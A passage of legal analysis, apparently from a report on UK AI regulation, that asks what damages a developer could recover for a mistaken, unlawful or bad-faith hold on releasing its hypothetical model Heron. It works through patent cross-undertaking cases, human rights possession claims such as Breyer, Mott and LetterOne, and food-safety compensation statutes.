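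Apotex nearly lost the award for a different reason. It would have made the drug in Canada, where a company associated with Servier held a separate patent. Servier raised this only after the evidence and closing speeches had finished, and Norris refused to consider it. Another judge did consider it in 2011, and Apotex had to return the £17.5 million with interest, according to *Server v. Apotex* (2011), a note from the barristers' chambers 8 New Square. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal in 2014. Lord Sumption confined the rule against profiting from one's own illegality to crimes and comparable wrongs, such as dishonesty, and did not think patent infringement qualified. Apotex had accepted, though, that its compensation should be reduced by whatever it would have owed in Canada.

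A testing body might similarly argue that Northmoor had trained Heron on books it had no licence to use. The Supreme Court adopted a more flexible test for illegality in 2016, but a judge would probably still deduct what Northmoor owed the authors rather than award it nothing.

### AstraZeneca and the lost head start

The eleven-month delay in *Astrazeneca AB & Anor v KRKA, DD Novo Mesto & Anor* (2014), decided by Mr Justice Sales, cost more, mainly because competitors arrived. The Slovenian company Krka had developed Emozul, a cheaper version of AstraZeneca's stomach drug Nexium, and its partner Consilient was ready to launch it in Britain in October 2010. AstraZeneca obtained an injunction on 8 October. The following July it lost a related case against another company and gave up, so Emozul went on sale in September 2011. By then several other cheap versions had arrived or were about to.

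AstraZeneca thought it owed about £6 million. Krka and Consilient asked for about £32 million. NIPC Law (2015), a barrister's blog, notes that their claim covered losses after the launch as well as during the injunction. They said that if Emozul had been the only cheap version for most of a year, they would have won customers and kept many of them.

AstraZeneca's economist wanted to estimate Emozul's lost sales from its sales after September 2011 and from the launch of a cheap antidepressant in 2009. The judge rejected the first comparison because a price war had begun by then, and the second because doctors are reluctant to change the medication of a patient who is doing well on an antidepressant. He preferred the evidence of the NHS pharmacists who advise family doctors on cheaper prescribing, and concluded from it that in the areas with most to save, about 70 per cent of prescriptions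 for this type of drug would have moved to Emozul within six months. Consilient's own early forecasts had been far lower, at around a quarter of the market, but better evidence had since replaced them.

He then took 20 per cent off most of the claim, because the pharmacists might have been slightly optimistic and because launches run into unexpected trouble. He took only 10 per cent off for some contracts that Consilient had been very likely to win. The calculation covered the period to 2015 and deducted what Consilient had planned to spend on the 2010 launch, not the smaller amount it spent in 2011.

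AstraZeneca also claimed that it would have cut the price of Nexium if Emozul had sold well. Its witness accepted that colleagues in Europe would have had to approve a cut, because some countries base their prices on the British one. AstraZeneca brought no evidence of what they would have decided, so the judge assumed that it would have kept its price.

The judge left the final calculation to the experts, and it came to more than £27 million. The Court of Appeal upheld the award in May 2015. According to 8 New Square's *AstraZeneca AB & Anor v KRKA dd Novo Mesto & Anor* (2015), it was the largest the Patents Court had ever made on such an inquiry.

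A more recent dispute involved a delay closer in length to the hold on Heron. An injunction kept Sandoz's version of the blood-thinning drug rivaroxaban off the British market for about six weeks in 2024, and Sandoz put its lost profits at about £3.9 million. It preferred to claim the extra profits that the patent owner, Bayer, had made in those weeks. Michael Tappin KC (2025) rejected that claim in *Sandoz AG & Ors v Bayer Intellectual Property GmbH & Ors*, because an undertaking is a promise to make good a loss, not to hand over a gain. Sandoz then asked for a more generous calculation, alleging that Bayer had obtained its patent dishonestly. Tappin rejected this too in his second *Sandoz* judgment (October 2025), because Bayer's motives did not make Sandoz's sales harder to estimate.

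If Northmoor had an undertaking, it too would probably get the same sum for its lost sales whether the testing body had been careful or spiteful.

### Which company in a group can claim

A frontier developer is usually a group of companies, and the one that signs British contracts may keep little of the money. In *Smithkline Beecham Plc & Ors v Apotex Europe Ltd*, Lord Justice Jacob (2006) dealt with a group that had overlooked this. An injunction had stopped three English companies from selling a copy of the antidepressant Seroxat, which two Canadian companies in the Apotex group would have made. The undertaking provided compensation for "the Defendants", which meant the English companies. After the English companies won, the Canadian companies tried to claim compensation too.

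They argued that GlaxoSmithKline, the patent owner, had made extra money at their expense, and that everyone had treated them as parties to the case. The English company Apotex Europe also tried to claim their losses for them. The Court of Appeal rejected all these arguments. GlaxoSmithKline's promise covered only the companies it named and only their own losses.

Suppose Northmoor's American parent owns Heron, and a British subsidiary sells it, keeping 10p of each pound of revenue and paying the rest to the parent as a licence fee. If the undertaking names only the subsidiary, Northmoor will recover a small part of what the group lost. Naming the parent should fix this. In the perindopril case, the Canadian company Apotex Inc was a defendant from the start, and it claimed 90 per cent of the group's profit. Bayer's undertaking to Sandoz expressly covered "Group Companies".

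The recoverable loss also depends on what the named company itself would have received. gunnercooke's *Recoverability under a Cross-Undertaking* (2024) describes a 1990s case in which an injunction stopped a company from using its licence to import a medicine. The company could not recover the profits that another company in its group might have made, but it could recover the royalties it would have charged that company.

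### The formula, and Heron's lost month

The calculation in these cases comes to roughly this:

Loss = (M + R − P − C) × (1 − s) + interest

M is the margin on the sales that the hold prevented, R is the margin on later sales that went to rivals because of the hold, and P is the margin on sales that customers merely postponed. C is any other cost the developer avoided, and s is the chance that the launch would have been delayed by the same amount anyway.

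The margin is the revenue left after the costs of supplying the model, chiefly the computing power to run it and the cloud host's share. Northmoor had paid to train Heron before March, so the training cost is not deducted. A developer that loses money overall because of its training costs can therefore still have lost profits to claim.

All the figures for Heron are invented. The example assumes that it would have earned £1 million a day in the UK, with a margin of 60 per cent. Over 30 days that is £30 million of revenue and £18 million of margin. If half the customers buy Heron in April instead, £9 million of loss remains. Heron's assumed daily sales are more than four times those of Servier's perindopril, which sold £74 million over eleven months, or roughly £220,000 a day.

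These figures assume that no rival appears until the summer. The table shows how much a rival's launch date can change them.

| When a rival launches in the UK | Heron's sales without a hold | Margin on those sales | Postponed sales (margin) | Later sales lost (margin) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the summer | £30m | £18m | −£9m | none | £9m |
| On 11 March, during the hold | £24m | £14.4m | −£3.6m | +£5.4m | £16.2m |
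| In mid-February, before Heron | £18m | £10.8m | −£5.4m | none | £5.4m |

In the second row, Heron would have earned £1 million a day for ten days and, once it had a competitor, £700,000 a day for the other twenty. Only a quarter of the sales are postponed, because customers who need a model in March can buy the competitor's instead. Some of them stay with the competitor, which costs Northmoor £100,000 a day in revenue for three months after the hold. In the third row, Heron would have earned £600,000 a day and would have had no lead over competitors, because the market was already divided.

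The testing body might argue that the rival would have launched on 11 March whatever happened to Heron. Northmoor might argue that the rival rushed out its model because Heron was not on the market. The judge could follow Norris and assign a probability to each. If the rival would otherwise have waited until summer, Heron would have earned the full £30 million in March, and the loss would be £18.9 million with the other assumptions unchanged. With a one-third chance of that loss and a two-thirds chance of a £16.2 million loss, the figure would be £17.1 million.

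How a judge treats the chance that the launch would have slipped anyway depends on whether the claimant's own decisions or other people's would have caused the delay. Suppose there was a 25 per cent chance that Heron would not have been ready until the end of March. If that depended on Northmoor's own engineers, the judge would find that a launch on 1 March was more likely than not and award the full £9 million. If it depended on whether the cloud host could supply enough machines in time, the judge would probably reduce the award by a quarter, to £6.75 million. A judge might also deduct something for ordinary bad luck, as in the Emozul case.

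The comparison changes again if Northmoor claims that the procedure was unfair. An undertaking covers the loss caused by the order, so the judge compares what happened with a March in which there was no order. In a claim about unfairness, the judge would ask what a fair testing body would have done. If a proper hearing would have had a 40 per cent chance of allowing Heron on sale after ten days, and would otherwise have changed nothing, Northmoor lost a 40 per cent chance of twenty more days on sale. At £300,000 a day, that chance is worth £2.4 million.

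Interest comes last. At an assumed 5 per cent a year, two years' simple interest on £9 million adds £900,000.

### UK and worldwide loss

The US launch of Heron went ahead, so Northmoor has no lost American sales to claim. Some British customers may have bought Heron through an American office, in which case Northmoor kept those sales.

Suppose Northmoor holds back the launch everywhere, and Heron would have earned £20 million a day worldwide, including the £1 million from the UK. On the same assumptions about margin and postponed sales, a month's delay would cost £180 million instead of £9 million. The two sides would then argue, as the US government and Anthropic might have over Fable 5, about whether the other £171 million resulted from the developer's own choice.

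No rule would stop a court from counting foreign losses, but Northmoor would have to show that the order caused them. The judge would probably ask why it could not check billing addresses and payment cards to exclude UK users, and how other companies keep products out of particular countries. Even if Northmoor answered well, it would normally recover only losses of a kind that the testing body could have foreseen. It should therefore warn the testing body in writing, with figures, before the order takes effect that a UK hold will stop the launch everywhere. The warning may also persuade the body to choose a narrower order.

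A developer's claim for worldwide losses is clearest when the delayed model is open-weight, because the developer cannot publish the files in the US without also making them available in the UK. A UK hold would in practice delay the release everywhere. However, the developer might earn little from the files themselves and find it hard to prove how much it lost from a month's delay.

Northmoor might also lose American customers who read that British testers considered Heron dangerous. To claim for this loss, it would have to separate these customers from those who left for ordinary reasons, and show that they left because of the order rather than the test result, which might have become public anyway.

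### What is harder for AI models

Nexium's patent was due to expire in 2014, so the experts in the Emozul case could plot sales over several years. Heron may have only six months before Northmoor replaces it. If the replacement arrives on 1 September regardless of the March hold, Heron loses one of those six months, and sales that look postponed may be lost. One of Servier's experts made an error of this kind, and Norris pointed out that Apotex had a finite time to earn profits and could never recover the lost part. But if the hold also delayed the replacement until October, Heron would still get its sixth month, and the loss would move to the next model.

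Apotex had no perindopril on sale in Britain during the injunction, whereas Northmoor probably has an older model that customers can keep using. A customer on a monthly subscription pays the same in March whether or not Heron is released. If £400,000 of Heron's daily £1 million would have come from customers already paying that much for the older model, Northmoor lost only £600,000 a day, and the £9 million falls to £5.4 million. Northmoor's billing records should show how many such customers there were, and a judge would view a failure to produce them unfavourably.

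Northmoor has one advantage over the drug companies because the same model went on sale in the US on the day it should have gone on sale in Britain. Its US sales are a far better comparison than sales of an antidepressant from 2009. They are still an imperfect guide, since Northmoor may be better known at home and British hospitals and banks may take longer to approve a new supplier. The first British sales after the hold are a poor guide on their own, because they include everyone who was waiting. Servier raised a similar objection about Apotex's first six days, suggesting that pharmacies had been stocking up, but it produced no sales figures to prove it.

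Customers' losses need a separate calculation. If Pellow loses £200,000 because its spring product is late, Northmoor can include that money in its own loss only if it has to compensate Pellow under their contract, and many contracts excuse a supplier when an official order stops it from delivering. To claim directly, Pellow would need an undertaking that covered its losses. The Northern Ireland health board had such an undertaking in the Emozul case and claimed the savings it had missed by continuing to buy Nexium. Pellow would also have to deduct what it would have paid Northmoor for Heron, and explain why it could not have used another model for a month.

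In the original example, Heron is unchanged after the 30-day hold, but a real developer would probably keep its engineers working. Suppose they make Heron faster during the hold, and the improvement brings in an extra £50,000 a day for the first 60 days after release, which is £1.8 million of margin. The testing body would want to deduct that and pay £7.2 million. It should succeed only if the hold caused the improvement, for instance because Northmoor made it using computing power set aside for British customers. If the engineers would have made the same change in March with Heron already on sale, Northmoor has gained nothing from the hold and should recover the full £9 million.

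## Human rights damages for interference with possessions

Northmoor can recover what Heron would have earned in March only if it has a right to payment. If Parliament gave the testing body an immunity like the FCA's and let it hold back models by issuing its own notice, without a court order, Northmoor could not sue for negligence or ask a judge for a cross-undertaking. Unless someone had acted in bad faith, its main hope would be a claim under the Human Rights Act 1998, which paragraph 25, the FCA's immunity provision, allows.

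The Act protects rights in the European Convention on Human Rights. The one that matters most to a business under a hold is Article 1 of Protocol 1 (A1P1), which the Jains relied on in Strasbourg before the government settled. It entitles every person, including companies, to the peaceful enjoyment of their possessions. The state may take possessions only in the public interest and according to law, but it may control their use if the general interest requires it.

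A judge asks whether the claimant had a possession, whether the state interfered with it, whether the interference was lawful, and whether it struck a fair balance between the interests of the public and the claimant. Failure to pay compensation can make the balance unfair, but usually does not.

### Signed contracts and hoped-for sales

A1P1 protects what a business already has, but not income it hopes to earn. The Court of Appeal gave the fullest English explanation of this distinction in *Department for Energy and Climate Change v Breyer Group PLC* (2015). Under a government scheme, owners of new solar panels received up to 43.3p per unit of electricity generated, at a rate fixed for 25 years. Panels became much cheaper, and far more people joined than the department had expected. On 31 October 2011 it proposed cutting the rate to at most 21p from April 2012. The cut would cover all panels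 registered from 12 December 2011, although the department had led investors to expect no change for panels registered before April.

In a separate case, judges ruled that the department's proposal would be unlawful because it would cut some people's rates retrospectively, and the department never carried it out. By then installers had abandoned many projects. Nineteen companies claimed about £195 million in total.

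One of the nineteen, Homesun, fitted panels to people's roofs under leases and collected the payments. The High Court judge sorted its leases by the stage each had reached on the day of the proposal, and the Court of Appeal agreed with him.

| Homesun's leases on 31 October 2011 | Number | Possession? | Nearest equivalent for Northmoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the customer, but not signed | 5,703 | No | A bank that has asked for a price |
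| Signed by the customer only | 1,774 | Only if there was already a binding contract | A hospital whose order Northmoor has not yet accepted |
| Signed by both sides, panels not yet in use | 1,974 | Yes, if the goodwill had a market value | The dozen firms with contracts |

The companies argued that a buyer of Homesun would have paid something for the leases Homesun was about to sign, so those leases had a value on the day of the proposal. Lord Dyson thought this made economic sense but rejected it because the European Court of Human Rights has consistently distinguished goodwill, built up by a business's past work, from income the business has not yet earned. He admitted that the distinction is not always easy to apply. A Swedish restaurant that lost its alcohol licence could rely on A1P1, since the loss reduced the value of an established business. A British family doctor whom an NHS trust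 had unlawfully suspended could not, partly because the law did not allow him to sell the goodwill of his practice.

Northmoor would lose most of its claim under this rule, because its contracts with the dozen firms are possessions but its expected income from people who would have signed up on launch day is not. If the dozen firms would have supplied £200,000 of Heron's expected £1 million a day, and the other assumptions stay the same, the £9 million loss from the previous section falls to £1.8 million.

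Northmoor might do better to argue that Heron itself is the possession, since A1P1 covers intellectual property such as trade marks and patents. In *Sporrong and Lönnroth v Sweden* (1982), the European Court found that Stockholm had interfered with landowners' property by forbidding them to build. They owned the land whether or not they built on it. Northmoor could say that it likewise owned Heron on 1 March, and that the testing body forbade it to use what it owned. That would probably satisfy a judge that A1P1 applies, but the judge might still treat the lost subscriptions as future income when deciding how much to award.

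A developer whose model is already on sale has a much easier task, because it has paying customers and a reputation that a suspension would damage, as the loss of the licence damaged the restaurant. Fable 5 had been out for only a few days when Anthropic switched it off, so a judge would probably look at the goodwill of the company's whole business. Northmoor could make a similar claim for its older model if the hold on Heron drove existing British customers to a rival.

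The position would change if Parliament required approval before release, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights's proposals might. The European Court usually treats the business behind a licence as the possession, and a restriction on the licence as the interference. A developer that lost its approval could therefore rely on A1P1. A developer still waiting for its first approval would have a much weaker claim, because A1P1 does not include a right to acquire possessions.

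### Informal pressure and control of use

The department argued in *Breyer* that its proposal could not interfere with anyone's property because it was only a consultation and had no legal effect. The Court of Appeal looked at the practical effect instead. It had to assume certain facts before trial, including that the department had intended the companies to act as if the change would happen, and that most of their planned projects were no longer worthwhile. On those facts, the proposal interfered with the companies' property. Lord Dyson added that most proposals affect nobody's property until they lead to a decision.

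The department also argued that the companies had lost money through their own commercial decisions to cancel projects. The court would not accept that this defeated every claim, because it depends on why each company cancelled. A developer that agrees to wait faces the same argument. If an official says that an order will follow unless Northmoor delays Heron, and Northmoor delays, it has a good reply, based on *Breyer*, to the argument that the delay was its own choice. That reply is much weaker against AISI, which cannot threaten to make an order.

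An interference can be too brief to count, but a month's hold at the launch of a new model is probably long enough. The hold would control the use of Northmoor's property without taking it, because Northmoor would still own Heron, could sell it in the US and would get the UK market back on 31 March. A state that takes property must normally pay compensation reasonably related to its value, while a state that only controls its use usually need not pay any, even if the owner loses a great deal.

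Some measures fall between the two. A company whose only product was permanently banned would still own the model but could not sell it in Britain, which may feel much like losing it. The courts do not have to decide which label fits, because they can consider how severe the measure was when judging whether it was fair.

### Why an unlawful hold is a breach

A public body cannot justify an unlawful interference with possessions. The Court of Appeal recorded in *Breyer* that both sides accepted this, and described unlawfulness as "fatal" to a justification. If a court has found a hold on a model's release invalid, and the hold affected a possession, the public body has breached A1P1 even if the model was dangerous. The court does not weigh that danger against the developer's losses, because A1P1 allows the state to interfere with property only by lawful means.

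That is how Infinis, a renewable energy company, won damages from the energy regulator, Ofgem. Electricity generators could earn certificates worth money under a government subsidy scheme, and Ofgem refused to issue them to Infinis because it had misread the rules. Infinis brought a judicial review, and in August 2011 a High Court judge found the refusal unlawful. It was too late for the company to collect the subsidies, so the judge awarded damages under A1P1. UK Human Rights Blog's *ROCing the law* (2011) expresses some surprise at the award, since its author had recently written about the many difficulties such claims face.

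The Court of Appeal upheld the award in February 2013. UK Human Rights Blog's *Lost renewables subsidies successfully claimed as human rights damages* (2013) notes that the result looks obvious to a non-lawyer but was relatively novel in English law. Nobody had to show that Ofgem was careless or dishonest. It had made an honest mistake about a complicated document, and under the ordinary law it would probably have had to pay only legal costs.

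Infinis had a stronger claim than Northmoor would have, because the scheme entitled it to the certificates. Infinis was claiming money it should already have had, and the loss was simple to calculate. A developer wrongly refused permission to launch has lost only the opportunity to find customers. An AI Act could strengthen a developer's claim by entitling it to approval once its model had passed certain tests, but the approval would still not have a fixed value.

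The Treasury faced a far larger claim from Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank. In 2009 the Treasury barred the UK financial sector from dealing with the bank, which it believed had connections with Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The UK Supreme Court quashed the order in 2013 because the Treasury had given the bank no chance to respond beforehand and had no good reason for singling it out when other Iranian banks presented much the same risk. The testing body would be open to the same criticisms if it held back Heron without first hearing from Northmoor and left a rival's equally capable model on sale.

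The Supreme Court also sent the case for trial to decide what damages the Treasury owed under the Human Rights Act, according to Steptoe's *UK Judgment Establishes Government's Liability for Damages for Sanctioning Bank Mellat*. In May 2015 the Commercial Court dealt with three preliminary points, including whether what the bank said it had lost counted as possessions. The bank first claimed $4 billion, later reduced to $1.6 billion plus interest, according to Lester (2019), *Bank Mellat settles UK sanctions damages claim*.

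The Treasury settled on 18 June 2019, just before a five-week trial. The terms are confidential, according to *Rebecca Handcock acts in Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2019), a note from Field Court Chambers, the chambers of one of the Treasury's barristers. The £1.25 billion in Lester's summary was roughly the size of the claim, though the summary can be read as saying that the Treasury paid that amount. Bloomberg's *U.K. Settles $1.6 Billion Damages Claim Brought by Iranian Bank* also reports that the sum was undisclosed, and that the bank's lawyers claimed the government had spent £35 million on its defence. If they were right, that was nearly four times Northmoor's entire loss in the example. At trial, the Treasury might have won much of the argument about the amount, because the judge would have had to separate the effects of its order from those of other countries' sanctions.

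A developer can't always rely on the regulator having acted unlawfully. In *Breyer*, the department's proposal would have been unlawful if carried out, but the Court of Appeal held that consulting on it was lawful, so the companies still had to show that the proposal was unfair to them. The Human Rights Act also gives a public body a defence if an Act of Parliament left it no choice. If Parliament required the testing body to hold every model that failed a badly designed test, a judge could declare the law incompatible with A1P1 but could not award damages for the hold.

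### When a lawful hold requires payment

In the mistaken version, the testing body acted within its powers and heard Northmoor's reply, so Northmoor would have to show that holding the release without compensation was unfair to it. Nigel Mott, a salmon fisherman on the Severn estuary, won such a claim in the UK Supreme Court in *R (on the application of Mott) v Environment Agency* (2018). His lease allowed him to catch salmon in 650 conical baskets called putchers, and by his account he caught about 600 fish a year, worth roughly £100 each. In 2012 the Environment Agency limited him to 30 fish to protect the salmon of the River Wye. It set limits of 23 and 24 for the next two years.

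The High Court judge thought the Agency's scientific evidence did not justify the limits. The Court of Appeal disagreed and found the limits a proper use of the Agency's powers, but held that imposing them without compensation breached A1P1. The Supreme Court upheld that decision.

Several facts helped Mott. The limits destroyed at least 95 per cent of the value of his right to fish, and he depended on it for his living. The Agency had not considered what would happen to him. It had also based everyone's limit on the catches of the smallest fisheries, some of which were hobbies with 50 baskets or fewer, so the limits hardly affected those owners. It had paid him not to fish in earlier years, including £35,000 for the 2011 season, and could have paid him again. Lord Carnwath stressed that the case was exceptional and that A1P1 gives "no general expectation of compensation". He said that courts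 should give weight to an authority's own assessment if the authority has properly considered whether the burden is fair.

In *Breyer* the Court of Appeal also found a lawful measure unfair. The department expected its proposal to save about £1.6 billion and had repeatedly promised not to change rates retrospectively. The companies had invested relying on those promises, and the court thought it unfair to refuse them a sum that was small compared with the saving. The department had also barely considered the effect on existing businesses.

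A developer could use this if the testing body had told it in January that Heron had passed, and the developer had then signed its contracts. The developer would need a clear promise. The testing body would reply that, unlike the department, it had saved no money at the developer's expense.

The closest precedent for a mistaken hold is *O'Sullivan McCarthy Mussel Development Ltd v. Ireland*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2018. The company collected young mussels, known as seed, in Castlemaine harbour in County Kerry and grew them elsewhere in the harbour. In December 2007 the EU's highest court ruled that Ireland had broken EU law by allowing shellfish farming in protected areas without first checking its effects. In June 2008, a month after the company bought a boat for €1 million, the Irish government temporarily banned seed collection in 24 places, including Castlemaine.

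The government lifted the ban at Castlemaine on 5 October, but predators had eaten the seed by then. Mussels take two years to grow, so the company had none to sell in 2010 and put its lost profit at €289,599. In 2011 scientists completed an assessment and found no reason to expect that mussel fishing would disturb the environment, so the ban, though lawful, had probably prevented no harm.

The Irish High Court awarded the company €275,000. According to the Irish Examiner's *Mussel firms' €400k order for damages is overturned*, the Irish Supreme Court reversed the award by three votes to two. The company also lost at the European Court of Human Rights, where it argued that the later assessment proved the ban unnecessary. The court replied that EU law had required the minister to be satisfied that there was no risk, so he could not wait for proof of harm.

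If Parliament required developers to prove that their models were safe, a hold would be almost impossible to challenge under A1P1 on the ground that the model turned out to be harmless. If the testing body instead had to show reasonable grounds for suspecting danger, Northmoor would have a slightly stronger case, but a judge would still be unlikely to blame the testers for not knowing on 1 March what they discovered on 29 March.

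The European Court gave other reasons that would count against Northmoor. The company kept its licence and could still harvest the mussels it had already planted, much as Northmoor could go on selling its older model. It knew that its business depended on permits and that the European Commission had taken Ireland to court. The government had given the harbour priority and negotiated with the Commission to reopen it. The judges did not question the judgment of the technical experts who had wanted more studies, and they were not convinced that the company had been unable to reduce its losses, for instance by buying seed from others. They weighed the lack of compensation as one factor, but it did not by itself make the ban a breach.

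Northmoor could argue that Ireland was obeying a court judgment that affected the whole country, while the testing body would have singled out one model based on its own test. It could add that a frontier model's lead is short-lived. But neither difference brings Northmoor close to Mott, who lost nearly all of his livelihood. A British start-up with a single model and enough cash for six weeks might come closer, particularly if the testing body ignored a letter explaining this. The body could make such a claim much harder by recording, before it made the order, what the hold would cost the developer and why it thought a shorter or narrower hold would not be enough.

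National security makes claims harder still, as the investment group LetterOne found. In January 2021 LetterOne, whose founders were Russian nationals, bought a dormant broadband company for £100 and renamed it Upp. The month before, an official had told the group that she "could not imagine" the government intervening. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 came into force a year after the purchase and applied to it retrospectively. In December 2022 ministers ordered LetterOne to sell Upp because Russia might put pressure on the founders. By the time it sold Upp to Virgin Media O2 in September 2023, LetterOne had invested £143.7 million. The price was far below what LetterOne thought Upp was worth, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK Court Rules No Right to Fair Value Compensation*.

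LetterOne asked for damages to make up the difference. Mrs Justice Farbey rejected the claim in *LetterOne v SSBEIS* (High Court, 2024). She thought national security had to prevail over the group's financial interests, its owners had not lost their livelihoods, and sophisticated investors should not be surprised to lose money on investments that threaten national security.

On appeal, LetterOne argued that this was a false choice, because the government could have protected national security by forcing the sale and still have paid for the loss. It also argued that it could not have asked for clearance before buying, since the Act was not yet in force. The Court of Appeal's *L1T FM Holdings Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025) sets out earlier decisions that help both sides. A state that takes a single property for a limited local purpose will probably have to pay something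 close to market value, but it may pay less when it is pursuing a much broader policy. The judges assessed proportionality for themselves and dismissed the appeal on 28 November 2025. *UK Court of Appeal rejects Letter One's appeal on compensation under A1P1* (Lester, 2025) reports that they relied on the wide margin of judgment the government has in national security cases. The government had also refused a request for financial assistance, which the Act allows but does not require.

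LetterOne's false-choice argument is good and fits a release hold well, because paying Northmoor on 31 March would not have made the March hold any less effective. But a 30-day hold is much milder than a forced sale, which is permanent. If the government need not make up LetterOne's losses, it is hard to see why it should have to make up Northmoor's. Northmoor's best answer is that LetterOne accepted there was a real risk and received the price of its company, while Heron was safe and Northmoor received nothing.

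### Making the claim

Section 7 of the Human Rights Act allows a victim of a breach to sue the public authority, or to rely on the Convention in other proceedings. The time limit is one year from the act complained of, unless the court thinks a longer period would be fair in the circumstances. If the procedure has a shorter limit, that applies instead, so a claim made in a judicial review must meet the three-month deadline. Northmoor should therefore include a request for damages when it challenges the hold. In the mistaken version, if the testers had found their fault two years later, Northmoor could ask for more time because it could not have known about the fault.

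Only a court that can award damages or compensation in civil proceedings can award damages under section 8. A specialist tribunal hearing developers' appeals might not have that power, in which case Northmoor would need a separate claim. LetterOne wanted the High Court to find a breach and then transfer the case to another part of the court to calculate the damages, and a large claim by a developer would probably proceed the same way.

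Even if the court finds a breach, the claimant has no automatic right to damages. The judge must be satisfied that an award is necessary to give "just satisfaction", after considering any other remedy and the consequences of the decision, and must take account of how the European Court awards compensation. A judge who has cancelled a hold on its second day may think the cancellation is enough. Mondaq's (2011) account of the Infinis case described damages under the Act as rare.

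The main principles are that the breach must have caused the loss and that the award should, as far as possible, put the claimant where it would have been without the breach. The High Court judge in *Breyer* took these to be beyond argument. For financial loss, the calculation should be much like the one under an undertaking, but it covers only losses that relate to a possession. The judge allowed the solar companies to claim lost profits only on their signed contracts and the goodwill connected with them. The European Court does not award damages to punish a state, and English courts follow it.

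A claimant may get no damages for an unfair procedure if they cannot show that a fair one would have led to a better result. In *Kingsley v United Kingdom* (2002), the casino regulator had barred an executive from the industry after a hearing that did not appear impartial. The European Court found a breach of his right to a fair hearing but awarded nothing for his lost career, because it would not guess what an impartial body would have decided. The court has sometimes compensated people for losing a real chance of a better result, so an English judge would have some choice between the two approaches.

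### Foreign developers

A foreign developer can claim, since A1P1 protects "every natural or legal person" and does not mention nationality. Bank Mellat was Iranian, and one of the two LetterOne claimants was a Luxembourg company. The Convention covers people within a state's jurisdiction, and a UK order about what an American company may sell in Britain would probably bring the company within UK jurisdiction for that purpose, even if it had no office there. A developer owned by a foreign government would have to show that it runs as an ordinary business, separately from that government, because states cannot use companies to bring these claims against each other.

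A1P1 also says that any taking of property must comply with the general principles of international law. The European Court has interpreted this as extra protection for foreigners, since international law has traditionally required states to pay for foreign property that they take. This protection would not help Northmoor much, because a hold does not take its property.

The group's structure matters more. Bank Mellat claimed for the losses of an English bank in which it was the majority shareholder, but the Court of Appeal ruled out that part of its claim in 2016, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Bank Mellat's $4bn claim* (2016). ICLR's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 5)* (2016) shows that the argument was about whether the English bank was a victim that could sue for itself. Northmoor's British subsidiary should therefore claim for its own losses on the contracts with the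 dozen firms. If it passes 90p in each pound to its American parent as a licence fee, the parent should join the claim and rely on its licence agreement, which is also a signed contract.

### The three holds on Heron

In the unlawful version, the June judgment establishes that the hold was invalid, and the testing body cannot defend it by arguing that Heron was dangerous. The hold breached Northmoor's A1P1 rights in relation to at least the dozen contracts. Northmoor lost £1.8 million on those contracts, on the earlier figures, but it would recover the full amount only if a fair procedure would have allowed Heron on sale on 1 March. If a hearing would have had a 40 per cent chance of ending the hold after ten days, the lost chance is worth £480,000. If the hearing would have changed nothing, or the judge followed *Kingsley* and refused to guess, Northmoor might receive only a statement that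 the testing body had breached its rights.

Pellow and the cloud host would be better off under A1P1 than under any route discussed so far. Their contracts with Northmoor are possessions, and the hold interfered with them. They wouldn't need a duty of care or an undertaking that covers them. Some of the solar companies in *Breyer* were also suppliers. Pellow probably couldn't claim for lost sales to surgeries that had only expressed an interest in its spring product. It would also have to show that the hold affected it directly and seriously enough to make it a victim.

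In the mistaken version, Northmoor would almost certainly recover nothing. The hold was lawful, lasted a month, protected the public against what looked like a serious danger and left the rest of the business running. The two days between the discovery of the fault and the end of the hold are probably too short to matter. If the testers had instead found the fault on 5 March and told nobody for three weeks, Northmoor could argue that from that day the hold was unlawful, or at least served no purpose that could justify it. This would be a better claim than the negligence claim Lonrho tried to bring against the trade secretary, because Northmoor would not need to establish a duty of care.

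In the bad-faith version the hold is unlawful, so the breach of A1P1 is clear, but Northmoor could recover more through misfeasance. That claim could cover the sales it had hoped to make as well as those under contract, and perhaps extra damages to punish the official's conduct. Northmoor could not recover twice for the same loss. A1P1 would be useful mainly if the internal messages never came to light. Northmoor could then ask a court to find that no reasonable regulator would have held a model that had passed every test. If it succeeded, it would recover up to £1.8 million without having to prove what the official was thinking.

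## Laws that pay for some mistaken holds

In a few fields, an Act of Parliament requires a public body to compensate a business for an honest, careful and lawful decision that proved unnecessary. If Heron were a cheese or a toy, such an Act might compensate Northmoor for a mistaken hold, for which the ordinary law and the human rights protection for possessions would almost certainly give it nothing. None of these schemes covers AI models, but anyone drafting an AI bill could copy one.

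### Seized food and closed kitchens

Under section 9 of the *Food Safety Act 1990*, a council officer who inspects food and thinks it unsafe can serve a notice ordering the person in charge not to move it or use it for human consumption. The officer then has 21 days to decide whether the food is safe. If it is, the officer must withdraw the notice immediately. Otherwise the officer seizes the food and takes it to a magistrate, who decides whether to condemn it.

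If the officer withdraws the notice, or the magistrate refuses to condemn the food, section 9(7) requires the council to compensate the food's owner for "any depreciation in its value" that the officer's action caused. The owner does not have to show that anyone was careless, and an arbitrator settles any dispute. But only the owner can claim, and only for the food's lost value. A restaurant that lost a weekend's bookings because it had planned its menu around the food would get nothing for them.

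The sums are often small. In one Supreme Court case, an official vet had rejected the carcass of a bull that cost about £1,360. Meat traders argued that a magistrate should be able to decide whether the vet was wrong, and that compensation might be payable if the magistrate refused to condemn the carcass.

Under section 12, an officer who finds an imminent risk of injury to health can immediately shut down a food business, or one of its processes, by serving a notice. The notice lapses after three days unless the officer has applied to a magistrates' court for an order by then. The officer must warn the owner at least a day before applying. Under section 12(10) the council must compensate the owner for "any loss suffered by reason of his complying with the notice", unless the officer applied in time and the court was satisfied that the risk existed when the officer served the notice.

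This covers lost trade as well as spoiled stock. Even an owner whose kitchen really was dangerous can be compensated if the officer missed the deadline. The solicitor Suzanne Gallagher, writing for caterers, describes the same right under the hygiene rules. If the officer fails to get the order, the business can seek compensation for what it lost by complying with the notice.

However, section 12(10) provides compensation only for losses caused by the notice. Once the court makes an order, the business stays closed on the court's authority, and the subsection provides no compensation for the weeks that follow, even if it turns out there was no danger.

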